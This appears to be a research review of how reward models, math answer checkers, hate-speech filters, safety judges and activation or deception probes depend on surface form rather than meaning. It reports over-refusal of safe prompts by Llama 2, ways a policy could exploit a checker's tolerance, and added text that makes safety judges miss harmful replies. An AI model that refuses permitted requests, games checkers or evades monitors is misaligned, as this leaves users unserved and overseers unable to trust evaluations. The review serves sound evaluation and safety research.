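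In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, identified every point except the hashtags. The smaller o3-mini identified none of them. It praised B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters, and it relied on that heading without checking the length.

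Both models get full marks here if only outcomes are tested. Their accuracy was similar over the whole set, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4 on that measure.

Wang and colleagues found that training a judge only to match the experts' choices made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons that concerned only style also became considerably more common. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' points, consistency rose to 0.37.

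A low score doesn't prove that a judge is relying on form. Its choice may rest on good reasons that the experts didn't list, and the reasons it writes may not be what determined its choice. The researchers call the pattern "deceptive alignment", which elsewhere usually implies that a model is hiding its aims, but they measured only whether the judge's reasons matched the experts'. A paired test would be more direct. Deleting the heading from answer B and running o3-mini again would show whether the heading determined its choice.

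### Tests with a known right answer

Mathematics problems don't need votes to decide which answer is better, because one is correct and the other isn't. They also make it easy to see when format happens to track correctness in a benchmark. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher, fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original score had come from recognizing the format.

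Ordinary paraphrasing had a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way and had a language model paraphrase the question and both answers. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on easy conversations and on reasoning, by 6.6 on harder conversations and by 11.8 on safety questions. These figures understate how many verdicts changed, because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. The test may also have included some paraphrases that altered the meaning, since the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

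In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length affects how often reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. For each grade-school mathematics problem in a set, they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model that judges solutions by correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often at either length.

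| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when it was concise | Chose the correct solution when it was verbose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects the familiar bias toward long texts rather than skill at mathematics. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove this bias, and those models now penalize verbosity. Padding a correct solution made the AllenAI model's choice little better than chance.

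An alternative explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose solutions introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated verbose from concise solutions, and removed it. The AllenAI model then chose the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time, which suggests that most of the loss came from length itself rather than from mistakes. They didn't test verbose incorrect solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the oldest model would choose a long wrong solution over a short right one, although its other results make that likely.

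The same reward models show why correlations mislead. On RewardBench 2, a newer and more varied benchmark, all five tended to score longer answers higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the oldest model and 0.37 for the AllenAI model. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the AllenAI model rewards length and might correct it further in the wrong direction.

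Fein and colleagues also tested two features that developers think about less often. When they added an expression of doubt to the start of the correct answer and left the incorrect answer confident, the reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Expressing doubt changes what a text says as well as its form, but it doesn't make a correct answer wrong. In the second test, they changed only the order of a question's answer options. On mathematics questions, the oldest model's accuracy differed by 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 24 points in mathematics and zero on another benchmark, so a test in one subject can miss a dependence on order that is large in another.

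### Rewrites certified by construction

Answer checkers for mathematics allow the strictest version of a same-meaning test, because some rewrites can't change what an expression means. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used such rewrites to audit four widely used checker configurations. The audit started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from standard mathematics datasets. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, such as adding a period after ½ or switching between two typesetting commands that print the same fraction. If a checker accepts the reference answer but rejects its equivalent, the rejection is wrong, and no annotator has to confirm the error, which the paper calls "certified". Tests on prose lack this guarantee, as the disagreements among Chen and colleagues' annotators showed.

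Deciding what counts as a failure still takes some judgment. A program that only tidies up strings isn't designed to find an answer inside a sentence, so rejecting "The answer is 5" isn't a defect. Xin therefore counted a failure only if the rewrite was of a kind that the checker is claimed to handle, and published the list of claims so that others could dispute it. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on rewrites that do change the meaning.

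| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict returned | Share of failures from whitespace and punctuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Three-stage checker using SymPy | 87.3% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% | 74.1% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of a shared set of equivalent pairs. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark can therefore depend on a setting that, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

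The three-stage checker compares the strings, then the numerical values, and finally the algebra, using the SymPy library. It accepted every equivalent answer it could parse, and failed only when it couldn't parse the text. The string normalizer always returned a verdict but was sometimes wrong. Fixing the three-stage checker would require a better parser, while fixing the normalizer would require better comparison rules.

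Whitespace and punctuation account for about two-thirds of the failures across the four checkers. An earlier guide from the company Hugging Face reported that one checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Xin's results suggest a simpler cause, such as a trailing period or a line break, which should be much easier to fix.

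The shares in the table depend on how many rewrites of each kind the audit included. For Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, half of the counted tests concerned whitespace or punctuation. A better measure is the failure rate within that group, which was 37.2% for the LaTeX setting and 50.0% for the plain one. Neither figure estimates how many correct answers a checker rejects in use, because real models don't add stray periods and line breaks at the rate the audit did. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the SymPy checker moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

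### How 10,001 passes for 10,000

Xin also ran changed-meaning tests, including one that raised or lowered the correct number by 1. Three of the checkers rejected all of these wrong answers. The SymPy checker accepted 16.0% of them, and its errors followed an exact rule.

In its numerical stage, that checker accepts an answer x for a reference r if the relative difference is at most one part in ten thousand:

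|x − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001.

The checker accepts an answer if its relative difference from the reference is at most 1/10,000, so the permitted error grows with the reference. It rejects 101 when the reference is 100, since the relative difference of 0.01 is a hundred times the limit, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, which is exactly at the limit. For a reference of 1,000,000, an answer can be wrong by as much as 100. The checker accepted none of the 1,081 wrong answers for references below 10,000 and all 206 for references of 10,000 or more, so the 16.0% acceptance rate is just the proportion of wrong answers in the test whose references were 10,000 or more.

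A tolerance like this makes sense for measurements and decimals, where 3.1416 should pass for π, but not for counting, where 10,001 is the wrong number. Here the checker compares values rather than form, as a meaning-level check should, but its standard of equality doesn't suit the question.

### From a dependence to its effect in training

A paired test can establish that a verdict depends on a feature, at least for the texts tested. It doesn't show what a policy will do when training rewards that verdict, and the numbers it produces often can't be used directly in the formulas for the best policy.

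Skew is an example, because it counts how often the feature raises the score and ignores by how much. If nothing else differs within the pairs, a reward model that adds 0.01 to the score of every list has a skew of 100%, and so does one that adds 0.62, as in the earlier example. But at β = 0.1, adding 0.01 multiplies the odds of a list by only 1.1, while adding 0.62 multiplies them by nearly 500. RATE measures the average size of the effect, but Reber and colleagues note that even this doesn't make clear how a model trained on the reward will behave.

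For answer checkers, most of the wrong rejections in Xin's audit are of the less dangerous kind, since a policy can avoid them by leaving off the final period. The tolerance error is a systematic wrong acceptance, but it may be hard to exploit. A policy benefits only if its answer is within 0.01% of the correct number on a question with a large answer, and a policy that can't solve the problem will seldom get that close. A policy that can solve it might learn to round large numbers, since the checker would often reward the rounded answer as much as the exact one. Xin ran no training, so whether this happens is unknown. The audit also covers only hand-written programs. Training experiments provide more of the evidence on process reward models and on the language models that developers use as answer checkers.

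## Paired-text tests of content filters and safety judges

Harmful texts often contain violent or abusive words, so a content filter can score well on ordinary test data by reacting to vocabulary. Researchers test for this with harmless texts that use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request often begins with an apology, so a safety judge can score well by reacting to the apology. Researchers test judges by changing the wording of a reply, or adding text around it, while keeping its harmful or harmless content the same.

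### The same words in harmful and harmless texts

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech filters. The researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Some harmless cases negate a hateful statement, for example by saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. Others quote or mention a hateful statement to object to it (counter-speech), or contain slurs that members of a group use about themselves (reclaimed slurs). Five trained annotators labeled each case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

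They tested four filters in 2020 and early 2021. Two were commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

| Kind of case | Right verdict | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit statement of hatred | Flag | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate | Pass | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Pass | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Pass | 28.4% | 18.5% |
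| Profanity without hate | Pass | 98.0% | 100% |

SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it passed nearly everything, including 91% of all the hateful cases. Perspective caught most hate but also flagged most sentences that rejected hate. It passed almost all the harmless profanity, though, so it didn't react to every strong word. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the filters had learned keyword rules for some words, such as slurs, and not for others. The other two filters shared one architecture but had different training data. One passed 20.6% of neutral sentences that name a group and the other passed 58.7%, which suggests that the data contributed to the difference.

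*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies the same design to language models' own refusals. It has 250 safe prompts, such as one about how to kill a Python process, and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, such as one about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions that put a violent or criminal act in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. A Mistral model refused almost no safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

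The researchers attribute the wrong refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same model fully refused only 14% of the safe prompts when the researchers removed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation.

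Developers now use XSTest on guard models too, and researchers have tried it on activation probes. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compared seven guard models on replies to XSTest prompts. Their F1 scores, which combine missed harm and wrong flags into one number, ranged from 63.4 to 94.7 out of 100. PolyGuard scored lowest, though it had the highest average of the seven on five benchmarks of harmful prompts.

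Zaratiana and colleagues also reviewed their own guard model's mistakes. It flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hateful and missed harmful requests that used indirect phrasing. Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmarks, which labeled a question about how to "wipe out the competition" unsafe and a request for a hit man safe. The researchers work for the company that makes the model and have a reason to blame the labels, but those examples are convincing.

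In one direct test of paraphrased texts, "unsafe" verdicts seem to have depended far more on wording than "safe" verdicts did. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compared the verdicts of six open guard models on texts before and after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing reversed fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts, but between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts. Several of the rates for "unsafe" verdicts are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that few texts fell into that group, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The test also can't show whether the original or the reversed verdict was right.

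### Five systems in eleven languages

If a filter relies on vocabulary, its mistakes should vary with how much of a language's vocabulary it covers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested this on five systems, using HateCheck for English and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) for ten other languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test cases. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion).

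Sabadin and colleagues took two sets of cases from each language. The harmless set included counter-speech, negated hate, profanity and sentences that name a group. The hateful set contained only implicit hate, such as the statement that some group belongs in a zoo, with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Flagging a harmless case is a wrong rejection, and missing implicit hate is a wrong acceptance.

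| System | English: harmless cases flagged | English: implicit hate missed | Arabic: harmless cases flagged | Arabic: implicit hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

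In every language, the keyword list flags any text that contains a listed word. In English, many listed words matched, so it flagged more than half of the harmless cases. It still missed most implicit hate, which by design contains no slurs or insults. It caught the rest largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also led it to flag harmless cases. In Arabic, few listed words matched, so it flagged almost no harmless cases and no implicit hate.

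Across the eleven languages, lists that flagged more harmless cases missed less hate, with a rank correlation of −0.91. Making a list longer doesn't remove this tradeoff. Restoring very common words to the English list reduced the share of implicit hate it missed from 60.7% to 45.7%, but raised the share of harmless cases it flagged from 52.7% to 70.2%.

Counting only wrong rejections makes the list appear to treat Arabic speakers far better than English speakers. Hindi shows the problem with this measure even more clearly. The list flagged none of the Hindi test cases, harmless or hateful. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, while the test cases use Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online does.

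### Ranking and the native-speaker standard

When a filter scores texts, moving its threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Sabadin and colleagues therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

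The keyword list outputs only yes or no, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases it flags and the share of harmless cases it passes. On the English cases, the list flagged 39.3% of the hateful ones and passed 47.3% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.43. That is worse than chance, because the list flagged a larger share of the harmless cases than of the hateful ones.

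The AUC also shows when a new threshold would help. At its normal threshold, PolyGuard's balanced accuracy in English was only 0.69 because it flagged so many harmless cases. Its AUC was 0.87, so a higher threshold could avoid flagging many of them while missing modestly more hate. In Arabic, its balanced accuracy was 0.58 and its AUC was 0.59, so a new threshold would help much less.

The researchers compared each system with individual native speakers, who had labeled the same cases when the test suites were built. The speakers' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.70 in French to 0.99 in English. A system fell short in a language if its AUC was below the speakers' balanced accuracy and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. This comparison favors the systems, because AUC measures how well a system ranks all the cases, while balanced accuracy is based on a speaker's single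 yes-or-no decision about each case.

Of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, 51 scored between 6 and 55 points below speakers of the language. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the standard was low because French speakers had themselves labeled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 0.85 against the speakers' 0.90. The English standard was unusually high because HateCheck keeps only cases on which annotators agreed, but 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages also fell short by at least 6 points.

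Larger guard models did much better in nine languages and hardly any better in the other two.

| | Average AUC in nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers (balanced accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In Arabic, the large Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless cases than the small one but also missed more hate (63.4% against 49.7%), so it was mostly just more lenient. PolyGuard's training included both Arabic and Hindi, so training on a language was not enough to ensure good performance in it.

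Chance alone produces gaps between a filter's best and worst languages, so these gaps need careful interpretation. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and a tester had 100 cases in each, the gap between the best and worst would average 9.2 percentage points. This affects their own conclusion that, excluding Hindi, PolyGuard makes the most wrong rejections and the most wrong acceptances in Arabic. The difference in wrong acceptances (missed hate) is larger than chance would explain, but the difference in wrong rejections is not. For wrong rejections, the gap between PolyGuard's best and worst languages was 12.3 points, and they expected 12.6 by chance.

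### Form or comprehension

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide largely on form. The keyword list does so by design. The conclusion is plausible for the guard models in English, since the small Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the counter-speech and half of the reclaimed slurs. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the guard models may not have understood the sentences well. A model that doesn't understand a language would also score near 0.5, even if it doesn't rely on vocabulary in languages it understands.

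Scarce training data doesn't explain every difference between languages either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 61 configurations of language models complied with harmful requests in ten languages. Of these, 22 complied most often in English. Most of the 22 were versions of Grok, and the study tested models' refusals rather than filters, but the result is evidence against assuming that English is always the best-protected language.

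The five-system comparison was also deliberately hard. The harmless cases often contained words associated with hate and the hateful cases didn't, so a system that relied on those words would tend to misclassify both. The results therefore don't estimate how often these systems fail on ordinary traffic. The harmless and hateful cases also weren't matched pairs. A sentence that quotes hate to condemn it differs from a sentence about a zoo in topic and grammar as well as purpose, and any of these differences could affect the scores.

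Developers built the guard models to judge requests to an AI assistant under a broad safety policy, but the test used them to judge whether a sentence was hate speech. PolyGuard received each sentence as if a user had typed it to an assistant, with no reply. Some of the wrong rejections may come from the mismatch between the safety policy and the test's hate speech criterion.

All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behavior in conversations. They didn't test their company's products, and they published their outputs and code. Their more ambitious claim is that a filter looking for harmful acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would work more evenly across languages than one looking for harmful words. They state this as a hypothesis because no suitable test set exists yet.

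### Safety judges and restyled replies

A safety judge can take a different shortcut and recognize refusals by their wording. XSTest tried counting refusals automatically by looking for stock phrases at the start of each reply. On the safe prompts, this method put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, while people who read the replies put it at 8.4%, including partial refusals. The method counted one helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with "I'm sorry to hear". On the unsafe prompts, it found a refusal rate of 67% for one Mistral setup, where people found 96.5%, because that model used other phrases to refuse. The automatic and human counts ranked the models in the same order.

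Language-model judges should be able to avoid such mistakes because they can read the whole reply. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each reply in three ways, as a list of points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of the rewritten replies, so the rewriting had hardly changed the correct verdicts.

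In one of the three styles, three of the four judges missed many more harmful replies. Their miss rates rose from 12% to 36%, from 50% to 70%, and from 2% to 12%. They also wrongly flagged fewer safe replies, so the style made them more likely to judge replies safe in general, much as a more lenient threshold would. The fourth judge became slightly stricter. A different style improved every judge's accuracy by one or two percentage points, which is only one or two replies.

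The sizes of the increases are rough estimates, since there were only 50 harmful replies and the largest increase was 12 replies. The researchers, who work at the AI safety company Dynamo AI, also added text meant to mislead the judges, and one judge went from missing 2% of harmful replies to missing all of them. Because that test involved deliberate evasion, it provides little evidence about how judges handle ordinary differences in style.

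### Apologies and other artifacts

Many evaluations ask a judge which of two replies is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about five kinds of harm. They edited the replies to introduce "artifacts", their term for features that should not affect safety, such as an apology at the start, a made-up source or a longer wording of the same content.

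In one test, each judge compared a reply with a copy of that reply that contained an artifact, such as an apology. The right answer was always a tie. Each judge's score was the share of cases in which it called the altered copy safer minus the share in which it called the original safer. The most extreme score for apologies was 98 percentage points, meaning that the judge almost always called the apologetic copy safer. Nine of the 11 judges favored the apology by 39 points or more, one favored the original by 49 points, and one called nearly every pair a tie.

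In the other test, which was closer to normal use, the judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the artifact to every reply from one of them. An apology changed a model's win rate by at most about 15 percentage points. The effect was smaller because most of these replies differed in substance, so the judge could also choose between them on that basis. Longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, although many people expect judges to favor long answers. The order of the two replies had a larger effect than any added text, changing win rates by up to 29 points.

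A judge's agreement with people didn't predict its resistance to artifacts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels by looking only for apologies. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. The researchers work at Cohere, which also made both the judge least affected by apologies and the judge that strongly disfavored them.

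### A fixed text around an unchanged reply

When a language model rewrites a reply, it may also change the content slightly. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving every reply unchanged and adding a short fixed text before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public benchmark, nine added texts and eight judges. One judge was a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, two were guard models, and five were general language models with a grading prompt. Two of those five used the same model with different prompts.

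The researchers counted how often an added text turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't, so the researchers had most of the judges score each original reply three times. The noise floor, the share of replies on which the three verdicts were not all the same, ranged from 0.5% to 4.8% among the language models measured this way. The researchers drew no conclusion about the judge with the 4.8% floor, because no added text changed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts.

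This is a strict standard. Suppose a judge is right about a reply with probability q each time, independently. The chance that three verdicts are not all the same is 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q). The chance that a right verdict is followed by a wrong one is q(1 − q), a third as large. A noise floor of 4.8% therefore corresponds to about 1.6% of verdicts changing from right to wrong by chance, so some of the 3.5% could be a real effect.

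The added texts changed few verdicts for most judges. For one guard model, no text changed more than 1.2% of correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", which was below the model's noise floor. The largest effect was on a general model with a noise floor of 0.5%, where one text changed 58 of 291 such verdicts (19.9%). The same text changed between 0.4% and 3.5% of these verdicts for three other general models. A different text changed 12.3% of the other guard model's. Nearly all of those errors recurred each time the researchers repeated the test, so running that judge again and taking a majority vote would not help.

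### Added tone and added claims

Some of the nine texts added only tone, such as a disclaimer or moral commentary. The others also made a new claim, for example about the purpose of the material or what the reply was doing. A claim is part of a text's meaning, and under some safety policies the purpose of a reply could change the right verdict. A judge that took that purpose into account would be reacting to meaning rather than form.

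Both large effects came from texts that added a claim. Averaged over all such texts, the two most affected judges changed 6.2% and 5.3% of their correct verdicts. For texts that added only tone, the figures were 2.1% and 1.7%, and no other language-model judge exceeded 0.6%. The strongest tone-only text changed 4.8% of one judge's correct verdicts. Over all harmful replies, it moved 14 verdicts toward "safe" and 5 toward "unsafe", a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that tone alone misleads these judges is therefore much weaker than the 19.9% suggests.

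The changed verdicts were still errors under the study's criterion, which was whether a reply contained usable harmful content, because all of that content remained. Two annotators checked a sample that included 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were the judge's mistakes. In the other 10, the benchmark had mislabeled a reply containing harmful material as a refusal. One annotator was an author of the study, and the other checked only 40 of the 145 sampled items.

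The two judges that shared a model differed only in their grading prompts, but the worst error rate was 19.9% with the first prompt and 1.7% with the second. The first prompt already told the model to judge content rather than tone. The second was shorter and asked only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The model could evidently recognize the harmful content, so lack of ability doesn't explain most of the errors with the first prompt. The study doesn't isolate which difference between the prompts mattered. With the second prompt, one text added to refusals caused slightly more wrong flags, 2.3% instead of 0.4%, but this could be chance.

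The judges in this study were small or mid-sized models, and the replies came from models at least two generations old. The results can't show how a leading model would do as a judge today.

### The effect on published safety scores

Benchmarks often report the share of harmful requests with which a model complied, according to a judge. In an invented example, two models each comply with 50% of harmful requests. One always includes text that makes the judge miss 19.9% of harmful replies, and the other never does. If the judge makes no other errors, the first model scores 40% and the second scores 50%. With a judge that misses 0.4% instead, the scores are 49.8% and 50%. If the first model includes such text in one reply in ten, it scores 49% with the weaker judge.

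The size of the distortion thus depends on how often models write such text on their own, which none of the three audits measured. It also depends on whether some models do so more often than others. If every model in a benchmark does so equally often, the scores are all too low, but the ranking may stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether added text changed the safety ranking of the four models whose replies they used. The order did change, but they don't attribute this to the added text because the models' scores were very close together. The ranking was already unstable before the text was added. Different judges rated different models as the safest, and all eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the original replies. For most of the language-model judges, drawing a new random sample of the same replies often put a different model first.

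Other differences between evaluations can matter as much as style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that did well in validation became unreliable when the attack or the tested model changed, and that the effect depended on the combination of the two. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety benchmarks, points out that a score also depends on the judge's prompt and on how the evaluators handle disputed replies. Scores from different judges are hard to compare, even when the judges ignore tone.

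Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting each safety score alongside how much it changes when evaluators add such texts to the replies. Their whole audit cost less than $10 in model fees. But it contains only same-meaning tests, so a judge could pass it and still miss harmful content. A changed-meaning test could use pairs of replies that look alike but differ in whether their instructions would work.

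## Experiments on monitors that read activations or reasoning

Content filters and safety judges check what a model receives or what it finally produces, while activation probes and reasoning monitors check what happens in between. Probes and reasoning monitors can also depend on form, even though a model that understands a request should represent its meaning somewhere, and a chain of thought should state the reasons for an answer. A probe is a small trained classifier, so it can learn shortcuts like any other, and a reasoning monitor still reads text, so it can respond to wording rather than meaning.

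### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

To build a probe, researchers run a language model on labeled texts, record its activations and fit a simple classifier to them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built probes for seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one public collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests, using the activations at the last token of each request. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two collections.

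They then tried the probes on other collections. The table shows three of the 14 probes, from one of the worst to the best.

| Model and harmful training set | Familiar data | New harmless requests (Dolly) | New harmful requests (HarmBench) | New harmful requests (AdvBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
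| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The Gemma probe flagged about 10% of the new harmless requests and none of the HarmBench requests, which is slightly worse than chance. All 14 probes passed most new requests, harmful or not. Grammar is a likely reason. The two harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, as does Alpaca, the set of ordinary requests used in training. A probe that separated questions from commands would do well on the training data and fail in this way on new requests.

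Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to separate these collections, so a high score on them is no evidence that a probe detects harm. The probes may still have used something other than vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy by different rules.

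A more direct test changed the meaning of each request but kept its grammar. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the collections. When GPT-4o paraphrased some of them to remove the original sentence pattern, the share that the probes correctly passed rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

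The test lacked a control with paraphrases of the harmful originals. This control was needed because the probes passed most unfamiliar requests anyway. If they had passed the harmful paraphrases too, the recovery would reflect only a tendency to pass any new sentence pattern. Vocabulary also mattered, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

### The activations or the training contrast

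Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They found similar failures in the first, middle and last layers, with three kinds of classifier, and in models before and after instruction training. But they trained all of these probes on harmful and harmless examples from different collections, which differed in grammar and topic as well as in harm, so the data didn't establish which difference mattered. A probe trained on the bomb and bread sentences with opposite labels could not have relied on the sentence pattern. The study didn't include such a probe, so we can't tell from its results whether the fault lies in the activations or in the training data.

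Two other results in the paper are relevant but inconclusive. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models were right on at least 96.5% of requests in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently use information that the probes did not. But the researchers didn't ask about the bread sentences, so the models may also have relied partly on vocabulary. In a plot of the activations, harmful requests were close to their harmless counterparts. But the plot shows only the few directions in which activations vary most, and a probe could use a direction that the plot leaves out.

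Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the training contrast matters for probes that detect deception. A model processed each factual statement twice with the same wording, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest, and the probe learned to tell the two apart. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In a larger model from another family, the instructions explained 71.0%.

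Even the best single pair of instructions didn't produce a probe that worked well on all ten test sets. It gave an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the standard pair. Choosing the best pair separately for each test set raised the average to 0.80, but this overstates what a developer could achieve in advance because the choice used the test results. Experiments on synthetic data do suggest that knowing the type of deception beforehand would help. Probes trained on part of a test set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, similar to the 98% that Wang and colleagues saw on familiar data.

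### False statements without deception

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes that other researchers published in 2025. They built situations in which a model says something false without trying to mislead anyone, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor's rehearsal. Any flag was a false positive because none of the cases involved deception.

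The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the cases of sarcasm, wrong-answer games and recital. They flagged less than 36% of the cases in which the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

Recital comes closest to a changed-meaning test. The researchers took lies that a model had told while playing a character and had the model recite the same words as an actor's line. Only the purpose changed, and the probes still flagged nearly all of the recited lines. Sarcasm and wrong-answer games are harder to interpret, because the model does produce a sentence it could recognize as false. Flagging that sentence is wrong if the probe is meant to detect attempts to mislead, but arguably right if it is meant to detect false statements.

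The lower rates are also hard to interpret. One set used the persona of an alien newly arrived on Earth, and the probes flagged few of the answers. Some of these answers may have been true, since in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The tests also contain no real lies, so they can't show whether the probes would still have scored real lies higher than sarcasm.

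### Probes that use more than wording

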